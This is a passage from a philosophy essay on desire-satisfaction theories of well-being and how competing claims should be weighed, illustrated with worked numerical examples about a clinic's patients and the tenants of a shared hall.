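Heathwood thinks someone could fully understand these totals and still prefer the smaller one. He imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between a life of decadence, with desires to match, while everyone else is miserable, and a life of toil that she will hate while everyone else flourishes. She sees that the decadent life would satisfy more of her desires, but she chooses the toil. People do the same for less admirable reasons when they avoid the dentist despite knowing very well what they will want later.

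A sacrifice that begins and ends on the same evening is harder to explain. Alice badly wants to go dancing, but she decides to help at a soup kitchen all night instead. If she stays because she wants to be there more than at the disco, she seems to get more satisfaction at the kitchen, so she hasn't sacrificed anything. Heathwood replies that the value of the disco depends on the desires Alice would have had there, for the song, the drink and the person she was dancing with. Those could have been much stronger than the desires she has about the disco while serving soup. A critic can stipulate that she would have spent the whole time at the disco wishing she were at the kitchen, but then it is no longer clear that the disco would have been better for her.

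Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, finds this approach incomplete. Suppose someone spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution when she could have been in the park. The work is dull, and she seems to be acting against her stronger desires. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that step 2 is false, because desires don't always motivate people in proportion to their strength. A weak desire to help could lead someone to hand out leaflets despite a stronger desire to lie in the sun.

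Heathwood's answer about Alice probably covers the leaflets as well, since the park would have given the volunteer new desires. But it leaves out how the day feels to her as she hands out leaflets, which Mariqueo-Russell's suggestion captures better. If that suggestion is right, the clinic has a practical problem, because anyone who measures the strength of people's desires by what they are willing to do will overestimate altruistic desires and conclude that the volunteer got what she wanted most.

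Either reply answers Overvold, so self-sacrifice doesn't force a desire theorist to exclude any desires. But neither reply helps Ben, because the three passengers still want Ana to recover. An unrestricted theory still counts those desires, so Ana still wins by 8 to 6.

### Ways of restricting desires

Overvold himself proposed counting only self-regarding desires toward a person's well-being, meaning desires for things that could not obtain at a given time unless she existed at that time. Ana could recover even if the passengers had ceased to exist, so their desires for her recovery don't count, and Ben wins by 6 to 5.

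This depends too much on wording, because a passenger could say that he wants *his friend from the train* to recover, and she can't be his friend unless he exists. Overvold therefore added that the person must have the desire because she is essentially involved in what she wants. Sobel points out that this still lets in desires it should exclude. A person's wish to do her duty or keep her promise essentially involves her, but keeping a promise can be very bad for her. The restriction also excludes some desires that seem to count. If a supporter wants above all for her team to win tonight, and it does, it is hard to deny that something went well for her, even though her desire is about the team.

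Another common proposal counts only informed desires, meaning those a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts. This can help the clinic assess its patients, since Ana would probably stop wanting the treatment if she learned that it wouldn't work on her. But Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, observes that informed and sensible desires can still have nothing to do with the well-being of the person who has them. The passengers aren't mistaken about Ana. If they knew about Ben, they might sympathise with him too, which would raise his total, but that would depend on their characters and not on who benefits.

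Counting only informed desires also creates problems. James Griffin remarked that he might well want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. Heathwood doubts that the restriction to informed desires is necessary. His example is a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries. A desire theorist can say that eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him on the whole, because being ill will frustrate many of his later desires.

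A third restriction requires the person to be aware that she has got what she wanted. Heathwood thinks it more plausible that Parfit benefits if he hears about the stranger's recovery, and this restriction, unlike Overvold's, lets the supporter benefit from her team's win. Awkwardly, it also implies that a spouse's affair does no harm to someone who never finds out and never feels its effects. Its consequence in the clinic is stranger, because who gets the treatment can depend on whether the passengers hear about Ana. Their desires don't count if they never do, but if the clinic plans to send them three letters, her total goes back up to 8 and Ben loses the treatment.

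Barrett's own solution is to count what a person desires *for her own sake*. Philosophers usually describe a desire as a relation between three things, a person *A*, an object *x* and a strength *s*. He adds a target *t*, the one for whose sake the person has the desire:

*D*(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*).

A father might want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and he may want it equally strongly either way. Barrett thinks the desire's target, the person for whose sake he wants it, is a basic fact about the desire that needs no further explanation. Something is then good for *A* to the extent that *A* desires it, for itself, with *A* as the target. The passengers want Ana to recover for her sake, so her recovery doesn't benefit them. Overvold's father wants college for his sons' sake, so he can do what he most wants and still be worse off. On this view, a parent can still benefit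 from a child's success, because parents tend to want it partly for their own sake.

The worry about circularity in Darwall's account of care arises here too, since "for my own sake" may just mean "for my own good". Barrett replies that the two can differ. A parent can say to a grown-up child who is thriving as a villain, "I want you to be a good person, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off." The parent's statement makes sense, so one can want something for someone's sake without thinking it would increase their well-being.

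A passenger might want Ana to recover for *his own* sake. Barrett says that if the passenger felt a real bond with her on the train, it isn't so odd to think that her recovery is good for him. If he felt no bond, the desire is bizarre, like the wish to count blades of grass, and such desires are a separate problem for desire theories. This reply seems fair, though it means that the proposal can't handle the strangest cases on its own.

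The table gives the result in the clinic when the passengers want Ana to recover for her sake and will never hear what happened.

| Desires that count | Ana | Ben | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 6 | Well-wishers can decide the outcome |
| Self-regarding | 5 | 6 | Includes doing one's duty, leaves out the team's win |
| Informed | Probably 8 | 6 | Sympathy can survive full information |
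| Those the person knows are satisfied | 5 | 6 | Undiscovered betrayals do no harm, and news can change the result |
| Held for one's own sake | 5 | 6 | Targets of desires are hard to check |

Barrett's restriction gives the most plausible account of who benefits, but it doesn't always protect Ben. If Ana's parents and brother replace the passengers, and each wants her to recover for her sake and also, with strength 1, for their own, then their desires count and Ana wins by 8 to 6 again. This seems right as a description of who gains from her recovery. But Ben loses because he has no family, like an orphan who competes for treatment with a child who has four grandparents. A better theory of well-being won't help him, because Ana's family really would be better off.

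### Letting people direct their own weight

Sobel instead concludes from his dilemma that we should stop assuming that well-being is what deserves weight, and let people decide for themselves what to put forward. When friends are choosing a film, "I'd like us to see this one" can mean that the group should see it, all things considered, or it can mean "this is my vote, but let's see whatever wins". Desdemona gave the first kind of answer, but the divider treated it as the second. If she had understood that the divider would take care of fairness, she could honestly have said that she wanted the cake. Iago would have said the same, and each would have got half.

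Under Sobel's **autonomy principle**, we should give weight to whatever an informed person would put forward if she knew how the procedure would combine it with what others put forward. She controls where her weight goes but not how much she has. Sobel says a version that let people control the amount would be obviously false, since anyone could then outweigh everyone else. He doesn't offer the principle as a theory of well-being. A climber who wants to reach a summit without anyone's help might put no weight behind it, but reaching it could still be good for her.

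The principle doesn't settle the passengers' case. They might reason that the clinic already counts Ana's desire, and save their weight for something else. But if nothing else at the clinic matters to them, they lose nothing by supporting Ana.

A harder case is a mother who, like everyone else, is due 10 units of weight and directs all of hers to her child. If the clinic follows her wishes, it gives no weight to her own broken leg. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen similarly argued that an idealist's willingness to sacrifice everything for a cause doesn't make it all right for other people to ignore his well-being whenever doing so wouldn't harm the cause.

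Sobel calls this a powerful objection and suggests an amendment under which others would always have to take a person's basic needs into account, and the autonomy principle would govern the rest. He argues that the objection supports only this amendment, not a return to well-being. If the idealist would rather put her weight behind the rain forest than great coffee, it seems fine to ignore the coffee, even though it would make her life go better. The same could be true of the mother's evenings out. The clinic should treat her leg whatever she says, but it doesn't have to give weight to her evenings out if she would rather that weight went to her child.

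We should also ask how she came to direct everything to her child. Sobel mentions people who don't put their own needs forward because their culture sees them as essentially nurturers, and he doubts that such preferences are fully autonomous. This qualification is sensible but hard to apply, because it is hard to tell whether a mother is devoted or has learned not to ask for anything, and for most devoted mothers both are probably partly true.

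Even if a mother's choice to give her weight to her son is fully autonomous, it affects other children. Suppose she, her son and an orphan each have 10 units, and the two children are competing for a single place. The children would tie if she kept her weight for herself, but her son wins 20 to 10 if she gives it to him. Sobel points out that choosing how to use a share of society's pie is different from choosing how large the share should be. That is a good answer when the thing being shared is divisible, since a mother who spends her own money on her son takes nothing from the orphan. It is less convincing when there is only one place, because her weight then works like an extra vote for her son, and the orphan has nobody to give him the same advantage.

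### Preferences about what other people get

Some people want others to do badly. Without the desires of Ana's well-wishers, Ben leads by 6 to 5. But his neighbour Dan might hate him and want him, with strength 2, to go without the treatment. If Dan's desire counts, the total for treating Ana rises to 7, and Ben loses.

Heathwood sees no reason why being fully informed must rid people of malicious desires, so counting only informed desires may not exclude malicious ones. Dan may know exactly what the illness is like, and that may be why he wishes it on Ben. Desire theorists can instead accept that Dan benefits when Ben goes without, and add that his desire is open to moral criticism. But the clinic would still have to decide whether to ignore that desire when choosing a patient.

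The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian who thought that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person, proposed ignoring it. According to Sobel, Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude only malevolent preferences. He later followed the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and excluded all *external* preferences, which are preferences about the goods and opportunities that other people receive, whether kind or unkind. The difference matters if Dan and the three passengers are both involved:

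| Preferences the clinic excludes | For treating Ana | For treating Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 6 |
| Malevolent ones | 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 |
| All external ones | 5 | 6 |

Excluding malice stops Dan's dislike of Ben from counting, but Ben can still lose because more people like Ana. If it is unfair for Ben to lose because someone dislikes him, losing because Ana is more popular seems almost as unfair, and the broader exclusion rules out both. It also helps Desdemona, whose wish for an even split is partly about Iago's share. The divider sets that wish aside, considers only her appetite for cake, and gives her half.

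The drawback is that much of what people care about no longer counts. A mother's wish for her child to get a school place concerns someone else's opportunities, so the school would ignore it, even if nothing matters more to her and she would benefit if it came true. Dworkin and Harsanyi can reply that the school already counts the child's interest. That explains why the child doesn't lose out, but not why the mother's own gain should count for nothing.

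So the broad exclusion doesn't follow from a theory of well-being. Sobel likewise reads Dworkin and Harsanyi as claiming only that an external preference makes no moral demand on others, without denying that satisfying it can make someone better off. Comparing theories of well-being supports this reading. If well-being is only pleasure, the passengers gain nothing, since they never hear the news. But Dan will enjoy gloating and Ana's family will be overjoyed, so a hedonist has to decide whether their gains should count, just as a desire theorist does. An objective-list theorist might argue that malicious satisfaction is never good for anyone, which would exclude Dan's gloating but not the family's joy.

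The kind of argument needed to exclude a desire depends on whether the person would benefit if it came true. The passengers wouldn't, so leaving out their desires is just a matter of describing well-being correctly. Ana's parents would, and on most theories Dan would too. Leaving out their desires requires a moral argument, for instance that a patient's claim to treatment should depend on what the treatment would do for him, not on how other people feel about him. A utilitarian can reply that the parents' gain is as real as Ana's, and that ignoring it needs more defence than counting it. This reply has some force in the parents' case, but many people will find it hard to accept in Dan's. Sobel cites one reason from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argues that society offends people's self-respect and dignity when it gives weight to mean motives.

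Excluding desires on moral grounds also means giving up a simple defence of adding up well-being. Consequentialists have traditionally defined the good without using moral ideas, then defined right action as whatever produces the most good. As Sobel notes, when Harsanyi removes nasty preferences before adding, he is already using moral ideas to decide what to maximise. The clinic could no longer defend its total in Sidgwick's way, by saying that well-being is good no matter who has it, because the total would leave out some of Dan's. Leaving it out might still be right. But if fairness to Ben is a reason to ignore Dan's desire, the clinic needs to explain why fairness should not also affect how it combines the remaining desires.

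## Strong desires and urgent needs

Suppose the clinic has set aside every desire it thinks shouldn't count, leaving only the patients' wishes for themselves. If it weighs these by their strength, whoever wants something most has the strongest claim to it. Scanlon (1975) argues against this way of measuring claims in *Preference and urgency*. He calls a standard for comparing different people's gains and losses *subjective* if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and *objective* otherwise. He thinks we generally use an objective standard when we judge how urgent a claim is, and that subjective standards give very counterintuitive results.

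In *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, Porter (2024) takes Scanlon to mean that an interest is urgent insofar as its effect on a person's well-being changes what support others owe her. Urgency in this sense has little to do with deadlines, and Porter objects that it misses something in the ordinary idea. If Hamlet has good reason to overthrow his uncle during an invasion, but broods for so long that many people die first, he does the right thing too slowly. Importance alone doesn't explain what is wrong with that. The objection seems fair as a point about the word, but it doesn't affect whose claim is stronger.

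### The monument, the mountain and the ball game

According to Scanlon, a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god has a weaker claim to help with the monument than to help with getting enough to eat, even if both kinds of help would burden other people equally. The man may have some claim to help with a project that matters so much to him, but Scanlon thinks it is weaker than a claim based on a truly urgent interest.

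Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) contains a similar contrast. If someone has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, his reason to get to the top may be much stronger than his reason to get rid of a headache, but other people have very little reason to care whether he makes it. Both examples support the same argument:

1. The person ranks his project above his need.
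2. At equal cost, other people have more reason to meet the need than to help with the project.
3. If the strength of his claims followed his own ranking, other people would have more reason to help with the project.
4. So the strength of his claims doesn't follow his own ranking.

The argument involves only one person's desires, so we can rely on the builder's own comparison of the two. If he were competing with a hungry neighbour, a critic could say that we had misjudged how much each of them wanted what he asked for.

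Nagel (1986) explains the second premise, at least for pain, in *Pleasure and Pain*, a section of the same book. He argues that we recoil from pain involuntarily, without needing a prior desire or a justification, and that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. Reaching a summit, by contrast, matters to the climber because he has made it his aim. The philosopher Thomas Hill finds this contrast between pains and projects plausible in Nagel's examples but doubts it as a general thesis. His doubt seems reasonable. If a scholar's only copy of a book she has worked on for twenty years is about to burn, a passer-by surely has a reason to rescue it, and a better reason than he has to fetch an aspirin for her mild headache. This example doesn't refute Scanlon's more modest claim, which doesn't imply that every pain is more urgent than every project.

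Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, drew a different distinction in 2012, between satisfying a desire and the happiness that results. Many people in Boston desperately wanted the Red Sox to win baseball's World Series in 2004. Their happiness when the team won gave others, even fans of the rival Yankees, some reason to think it good that they got what they wanted. But Hausman holds that satisfying their preferences, apart from their happiness, has no moral importance to anyone else. If a fan died in his sleep just before the winning play, a desire theory that counts such desires implies that his life may have gone slightly better because his team won, but it is hard to see why a stranger should be glad for him.

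Preferences can still be useful as evidence. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* contrasts theories on which satisfying preferences *constitutes* welfare with the view, which it associates with Hausman and Michael McPherson, that preferences are only *evidence* of welfare. The hall's managers could treat Ben's strong desire as a sign that he will be miserable without his choir, and count that misery in their decision.

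Hausman's view supports Scanlon's less than it first seems to. They agree that the strength of a desire doesn't determine the strength of a claim, but they could still disagree about the builder. If finishing the monument would make the builder happier than a decent diet would, then other people who use happiness to decide how to help should help with the monument.

### What a desire theorist can say

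Most desire theorists would probably feed the builder before helping him build his monument. They can deny that this shows much about claims, because hunger differs from an unfinished monument in several ways. To separate these differences, suppose a neighbour has a lorry for one afternoon and can fetch the builder a load of either grain or stone. The trips are equally long, and neither affects anyone else.

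One difference is that a man who eats badly will be weak and often ill, which will frustrate many of his later desires. Suppose that finishing the monument would satisfy a desire of strength 20, while a poor diet would frustrate desires adding up to 2 in each of the next 24 months. The stone is then worth 20 and the grain 48, even though the builder now prefers the stone, just as Overvold's father preferred the life that contained less satisfaction. A desire theorist who counts satisfaction over a whole life can recommend the grain. She accepts that a person's claims may not match his own ranking, but she still measures them by his desires.

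We can change the numbers so that the stone outweighs the grain, for instance by supposing that the builder hardly minds being hungry. Many people would still fetch the grain, but such a builder is so unusual that their reaction to him is weaker evidence.

Another reply is that people may not take in the stipulation about equal cost. In ordinary life food is much cheaper than monuments, and it is fairly easy to tell whether someone is hungry. A policy of helping whoever claims the strongest desire would also reward exaggeration. So a utilitarian who cared only about satisfying desires could adopt "needs first" as a working rule. This explains well why officials should use an objective standard, but it works less well for the neighbour with the lorry, who knows the builder and faces the same cost either way.

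A desire theorist can say that the stone would benefit the builder more, but that he should bear the burden of his project because he took it up and could drop it, whereas nobody decides to need food. But choice doesn't separate projects from needs very well. The builder may have grown up in his faith and be no more able to drop it than to stop being hungry. And someone with a hangover brought the headache on himself, but a friend still has a reason to offer him an aspirin.

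Finally, putting the builder's diet ahead of his monument looks paternalistic. If the monument matters more to him, it seems that a neighbour who wants to help him should not bring grain. Scanlon notes that a similar idea underlies the economic theory of social choice, which studies how a society should base its decisions on its members' preferences. The theory takes those preferences as final and treats second-guessing them as paternalistic.

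In *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, Bruenig (2013) makes a related objection in a dispute over whether to give poor people cash or goods. He argues that a cash benefit is income like any other, so if it is wrong to spend income on religious monuments, the state should ban such spending for rich and poor alike.

Bruenig's point about cash is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Scanlon's claim about the strength of the builder's interests, because how much help other people owe someone is a separate question from what he may do with it. The state could set the builder's benefit by the price of an adequate diet, pay him in money, and let him spend it on stone. This resembles Sobel's autonomy principle, under which people control where their weight goes but not how much they have.

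The same distinction helps with the lorry. When only the builder needs it, it is hard to explain why the neighbour shouldn't bring what he asks for. But suppose the builder wants stone, a hungry stranger wants grain, and the builder's desire is stronger. If the neighbour fetches the grain, he isn't being paternalistic, because he isn't overruling the builder about the builder's own good. The builder's willingness to go hungry for the monument may give him a reason to put up with hunger, but it doesn't seem to give the stranger one. So an objective standard is easier to defend when people compete than when only one person's interests are at stake, although the one-person case avoids disputes about whose desire is stronger.

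Similarly, Ben's willingness to lose sleep for the choir doesn't tell the managers how to rank the choir against Ana's sleep.

### Expensive tastes

In 1981 Ronald Dworkin used the problem of expensive tastes to argue against the idea that justice requires making people equally well off. Someone who has cultivated a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied. If well-being consists of satisfied desires, and everyone should have equal well-being, the rest of society has to pay for that person's expensive tastes.

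How much expensive tastes count against measuring claims by desires depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose the managers have £100 to spend on the tenants' leisure. Ana likes library books and gets a point of satisfaction for every £1. Ben's choir needs scores and an accompanist, so he gets a point for every £3. To satisfy them equally, the managers must give Ben £75 and Ana £25, for 25 points each. To get the largest total, they must give Ana all of it, for 100 points. Ben's expensive taste therefore gets him most of the money if the managers equalise satisfaction and none of it if they maximise the total.

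A manager who adds up desires has a different problem, because a taste can become stronger as well as more expensive. Before Ben joined the choir, his desire for evenings in the hall might have had strength 2. Adding Chloe's 1 would have given rehearsals a total of 3, and the manager would have chosen quiet, which had 4. After years of devotion, Ben's desire has strength 7, so the manager chooses rehearsals by 8 to 4, and Ana has to give up her sleep because Ben came to love singing.

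Dworkin thought that people should pay for their tastes out of a fair share of resources, partly because they don't regard these tastes as bad luck. Ben, for example, wouldn't take a pill that replaced his love of singing with a love of crosswords. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve draws on Dworkin to make the related point that someone who ranked his possible preferences only by how easily he could satisfy them would lack any real commitment to a cause, a relationship or a set of values.

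The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that a person can be glad to have a taste and still think it bad luck that it costs so much. This seems right, and it is a reason to help Ben with the price of singing, but it doesn't show that the help should increase with how badly he wants to sing.

### Desires adapted to deprivation

Expensive tastes can make a claim look larger than it is, while people who have lived with deprivation may want so little that their claims look too small. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum both made the second point. Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, soon after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, though the widows were probably more deprived. Nussbaum described women in a dry part of southern India who were malnourished and had no clean water, but apparently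 felt no anger about it until a government programme made them think that things could be different. Her example is more relevant than the survey, which asked about health rather than desires and is therefore only indirect evidence.

Ana may be a mild case of the same thing. If she had kept ordinary expectations through her illness, her desire for quiet might have had strength 9 instead of 4, and quiet would win by 9 to 8.

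A desire theorist can respond by measuring welfare using a person's fully informed and rational self-regarding preferences instead of her actual desires, a proposal by the philosopher Richard Arneson that Voorhoeve discusses. This would correct Ana's preferences if she underestimated how much the sleep would help her, but it might not change them if she knew how much it would help and had stopped minding the lack of it.

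Another option is to discount preferences that result from coercion, oppression or an unduly limiting environment. Voorhoeve accepts that such origins might discredit someone's later view of her own welfare. But the managers would have to decide which environments are *unduly* limiting, and it is hard to see how they could do this without falling back on an objective standard of what a person should have had.

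Voorhoeve argues that changes in preference are a problem even when their causes are innocent. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's values. Paul rates lives from 0 (the worst he considers) to 1 (the best). He rates his present life at 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. He rates the banker's life at 0.3, but after becoming the banker he would rate it at 1.

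If we judge each life by the values Paul holds while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This ignores how much he cares now about remaining an artist. If we judge both lives by his present values, the change lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But we would then be judging his life as a banker by values he no longer holds, and averaging the two results would combine both faults.

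Adapting to deprivation is a grimmer version of what happens to Paul. If we judge welfare by the values people have at the time, teaching a sick woman to want less could make her as well off as treating her illness would, and would often be cheaper. But it is hard to believe this would do as much to meet her claim on other people. Voorhoeve himself suggests measuring welfare by goods that people with different values can all recognise.

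### Can we justify an objective standard?

These examples make it plausible that the strength of a claim differs from the strength of a desire, but they don't explain why needs should come first. Scanlon admitted in 1975 that the reasons for using an objective standard seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". They would be circular, for example, if we said that food is more urgent than a monument because people owe one another help with food, and then said that they owe that help because food is more urgent. This is clearly a risk on Porter's reading, which defines urgency by the support that people owe.

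To escape the circle, Scanlon needs a reason for ranking food above monuments that doesn't depend on what people owe each other. One candidate is that food is useful to nearly everyone, whatever their aims, whereas a monument to a particular god matters mainly to people who worship that god. In *Ideas of the Good in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Scanlon (2011) develops a similar idea about religious toleration. A believer follows his religion because he thinks he has most reason to live that way. He can't expect citizens who think the religion is false to accept that belief as a basis for law. But they can recognise that people have strong reasons to want to live by their religion, whatever it is.

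The builder's interest in religious freedom complicates the monument case, because other people can recognise that interest as important. The state would wrong him more seriously by banning the monument than the neighbour would by declining to fetch the stone. So the same project can support a strong claim against interference but only a weak claim to help.

The appeal to what nearly everyone needs involves a moral assumption, though it isn't circular. A utilitarian can ask why it matters how many different aims food serves if the builder would benefit more from the stone. In the religious case, Scanlon answers that citizens treat one another as equals when they treat their different reasons as on a par for political purposes. The utilitarian can reply that she already treats people as equals by giving equal benefits the same weight.

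In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) describes claims about reasons as the bedrock of his view, or perhaps the "shifting sand", and allows that some may be neither definitely true nor definitely false. This is candid, but it gives someone who would fetch the stone no further reason to change her mind. The best evidence for an objective standard is still our judgements about particular cases, which are strongest where a competitor has an obvious need.

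### Primary goods and capabilities

John Rawls and Amartya Sen each proposed a public standard for comparing people's shares when judging whether a society is just. Rawls's **primary social goods** include income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect, which are the features of institutions that help citizens feel that their lives and plans are worth something. Rawls thought that citizens need these goods whatever their aims, and that they are responsible for fitting their aims to a fair share. His standard therefore doesn't give extra income to a man with a taste for claret or less to a woman who has learned to expect little, and applying it doesn't require finding out how strongly either of them wants anything.

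Sen objected that people can do different things with the same goods. For example, someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money to get around a city than someone who can walk. Sen would compare people's **capabilities**, meaning what they are able to do and be. A person's capability set contains the "functionings" she could achieve, such as being in good health and taking part in social life. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat.

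In terms of capabilities, the builder's claim to food depends on whether he could afford a decent diet. If he could, but spends the money on stone for the monument, he is like someone who is fasting, and his poor diet doesn't show that he needs a larger income. If he couldn't afford the diet even without the monument, he has a claim to assistance, however little he complains.

These standards aren't theories of well-being, though they may look like objective-list theories. Income, for example, is one of Rawls's primary goods but is only a means to well-being. Scanlon points out that two people could do equally well by Rawls's or Sen's standard even if one was much happier and more successful. The standards deliberately leave out these differences because they cover only what social institutions are responsible for providing.

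Sen's standard is closer to a theory of well-being, since he regards the functionings people achieve as part of their well-being. But a capability set contains what someone *could* achieve, and a person with excellent options can still be miserable. A hedonist or a desire theorist could therefore use either standard to settle claims without changing her view of what is good for people.

The table applies the various standards to the hall. The numbers are the earlier ones, with Chloe's 1 again on Ben's side.

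| Standard for claims | Ana | Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of desire | 4 | 7 + 1 = 8 | Rehearsals |
| Happiness | 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Quiet |
| Pains over projects | Pain, which anyone has reason to relieve | A project, which gives others little reason | Quiet |
| Urgency | Sleep during an illness | A worthwhile project | Probably quiet |
| Primary goods | A fair share | A fair share | No direct answer |
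| Capabilities | Health | Social life | Depends on Ben's alternatives |

The urgency of Ana's need is separate from how badly off she is. A rich and otherwise fortunate tenant with the same illness would need sleep just as urgently, though someone who gives extra weight to the worse off might still put Ana first.

Putting urgent needs first could also leave very little money for choirs, since money that pays for a rehearsal could nearly always buy medicine for someone. In the 2025 paper, Scanlon discusses Elizabeth Ashford's argument that comparing the strength of people's objections leads to an extremely demanding principle of aid, and he agrees that such comparisons tend to be very demanding. If urgent needs always came first, Ben would have to wait until nobody had an urgent need. To avoid this, the managers could give urgent needs more weight without giving them absolute priority, but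 they would then have to decide how much more.

Rawls designed primary goods for a society's basic institutions, so they don't settle a dispute about one hall. The managers could borrow the idea by giving each tenant an equal number of evenings, to fill with music or keep silent. That might be fair to people with different aims, but Ana would still lose sleep on Ben's evenings, and an equal share of the hall may be worth much less to someone who is ill.

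Comparing capabilities doesn't necessarily favour Ana, because singing with other people is a way of taking part in social life. If the choir can use a church hall down the road, Ben can still sing when the managers choose quiet, whereas Ana can't easily sleep anywhere else. If the choir can't use another hall, each rule deprives someone of something on Sen's list, and the managers have to weigh health against social life.

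## Comparing people by a list of objective goods

If Ben's choir has nowhere else to sing, the managers have to weigh Ana's health against his achievement. Objective-list theorists often have to weigh different goods against each other, since their lists usually contain several. But the managers can gather the evidence such a theory requires without asking Ana or Ben how pleased they are. A doctor can tell whether Ana's health is improving, and anyone can find out whether the choir gave its concert. It also makes sense to ask whether Ana is healthier than Ben, because health is the same kind of good in both their lives. The United Nations compares countries in a similar way with its Human Development Index, which combines income, education and health. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013) note in *Liberal Resourcism* that donors increasingly use the index to allocate aid.

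Some goods are harder to observe than others. Many lists include pleasure, which is as hard for a list theorist to measure as for a hedonist. An outsider can count Ben's friends more easily than tell how close he is to them. A list also doesn't specify how much one good is worth relative to another, which is why health and achievement gave no definite result for the hall.

### Which goods count, and for how much

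In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker tests whether a good belongs on the list by imagining two possible lives for one person that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of that good. If that life isn't better for the person, the good fails the test. If it is better, we have to ask why, because the extra good may have brought others with it. For example, a life with more achievement might be better only because success is enjoyable. Hooker replies that achievement doesn't always bring enjoyment. People give up pleasure and friendship in pursuit of a goal, and someone may reach hers without ever finding out. If her life still seems better for her than one in which she failed, the best explanation is that achievement is good for her in itself.

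Hooker's list contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He finds it harder to tell whether living a morally good life belongs there too, so he asks whether we feel sympathy for people who don't live one. We feel sorry for people who have no friends, but not usually for people who behave badly, which suggests that we don't think a morally good life is a separate benefit to the person who lives it. Hooker recognises that a lack of sympathy is weaker evidence than its presence, because we may think that bad people deserve to do badly. He answers that we can blame someone we love and still feel sorry for them, but his conclusion is tentative.

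Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, an article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, observes that the two-lives test won't help anyone who distrusts intuitions. He proposes that the goods on the list have a feature in common, desirability, and that something is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Most people desire it most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they didn't want it before.
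3. The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Revenge fails the third condition. Reichlin argues that friendship and other affectionate relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health all pass. He treats widespread desire as evidence that something is good, not as what makes it good, so his account isn't a desire theory.

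Checking these conditions is easier than comparing imaginary lives, but running water seems to meet all five, even though it is good only as a means. Reichlin could restrict the test to things that are good apart from their effects. But he uses the test to argue that health is one of those things, so he can't assume that it is. The conditions seem better at identifying what matters to nearly everyone than what is good in itself, which may be enough for managers who need a workable list.

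The choice of list affects the comparison in the hall example. Hooker's list leaves out health, and he gives medicine and sleep as examples of things that are good only as means, so Ana's sleep counts only for the pain it spares her and for what she can do when rested. Reichlin counts her health directly, but he doubts that pleasure as such is an objective good, because it seldom gives lasting satisfaction. Chloe's listening counted for nothing on a list of health and achievement, but it can count as pleasure on Hooker's list and as aesthetic experience on Reichlin's.

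Neither philosopher says how many units of achievement a unit of health is worth, but Hooker argues that the value of a good depends on how much of it a person already has. In his example, you could pay for your niece to have a pleasant week at the beach, or for your nephew to take a week off work and finish a musical score. The choice should be based on how much each of them would benefit, which depends on how much pleasure her life already contains and how much achievement his does, as well as on the amount of pleasure and the size of the achievement you would be paying for.

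Suppose the benefit of achievement is the square root of its quantity. Four more units are worth √4 − √0 = 2 to a beginner, but only √20 − √16 ≈ 0.47 to someone who already has 16. If Ben has 16 after his years in the choir, another season of rehearsals that adds four units benefits him less than a quarter as much as it would a beginner. Diminishing returns may be right for separate achievements, but they are less convincing within a single project, where the last step can matter most. A nephew who has written nine tenths of a score might gain more from finishing it than he gained from any earlier part.

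Reichlin denies that the goods have a fixed order of importance, and he allows people to prioritize them differently. He adds that autonomy may be less valuable for people who find decisions distressing. So he seems to think that people may reasonably choose different goods, and also that the same good can benefit people to different degrees.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose the managers can pay for one tenant to take an astronomy course. Chloe has the background to learn a great deal from it, but she finds the subject dull and always will. If knowledge is good for her whatever her attitude to it, the managers seem to have a reason to enrol her. Many philosophers object that objective-list theories like this alienate people from their own good, because something a person doesn't care about at all can't make her life better for her.

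Hooker thinks that a good can benefit a person even if she resents it. He imagines a woman who resents a relationship for years before she sees that it was one of the most significant things in her life. She may then think that she had been better off than she realised. If this is true, Hooker argues, it doesn't depend on her ever having thought it, so the relationship would have benefited her even if she had never changed her mind. Her distress was also a loss, and it may have outweighed the gain.

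The example is persuasive partly because she eventually changes her mind about the relationship. If she had resented it until she died, we would have much less reason to believe it had been good for her. Friendship and love are also awkward test cases, because it is unclear whether someone can have them without caring about them. Reichlin makes this point about Richard Arneson's imaginary case of Samantha, who is supposed to love someone deeply without any positive attitude to the relationship. Knowledge is a clearer test, since Chloe could learn astronomy while bored throughout.

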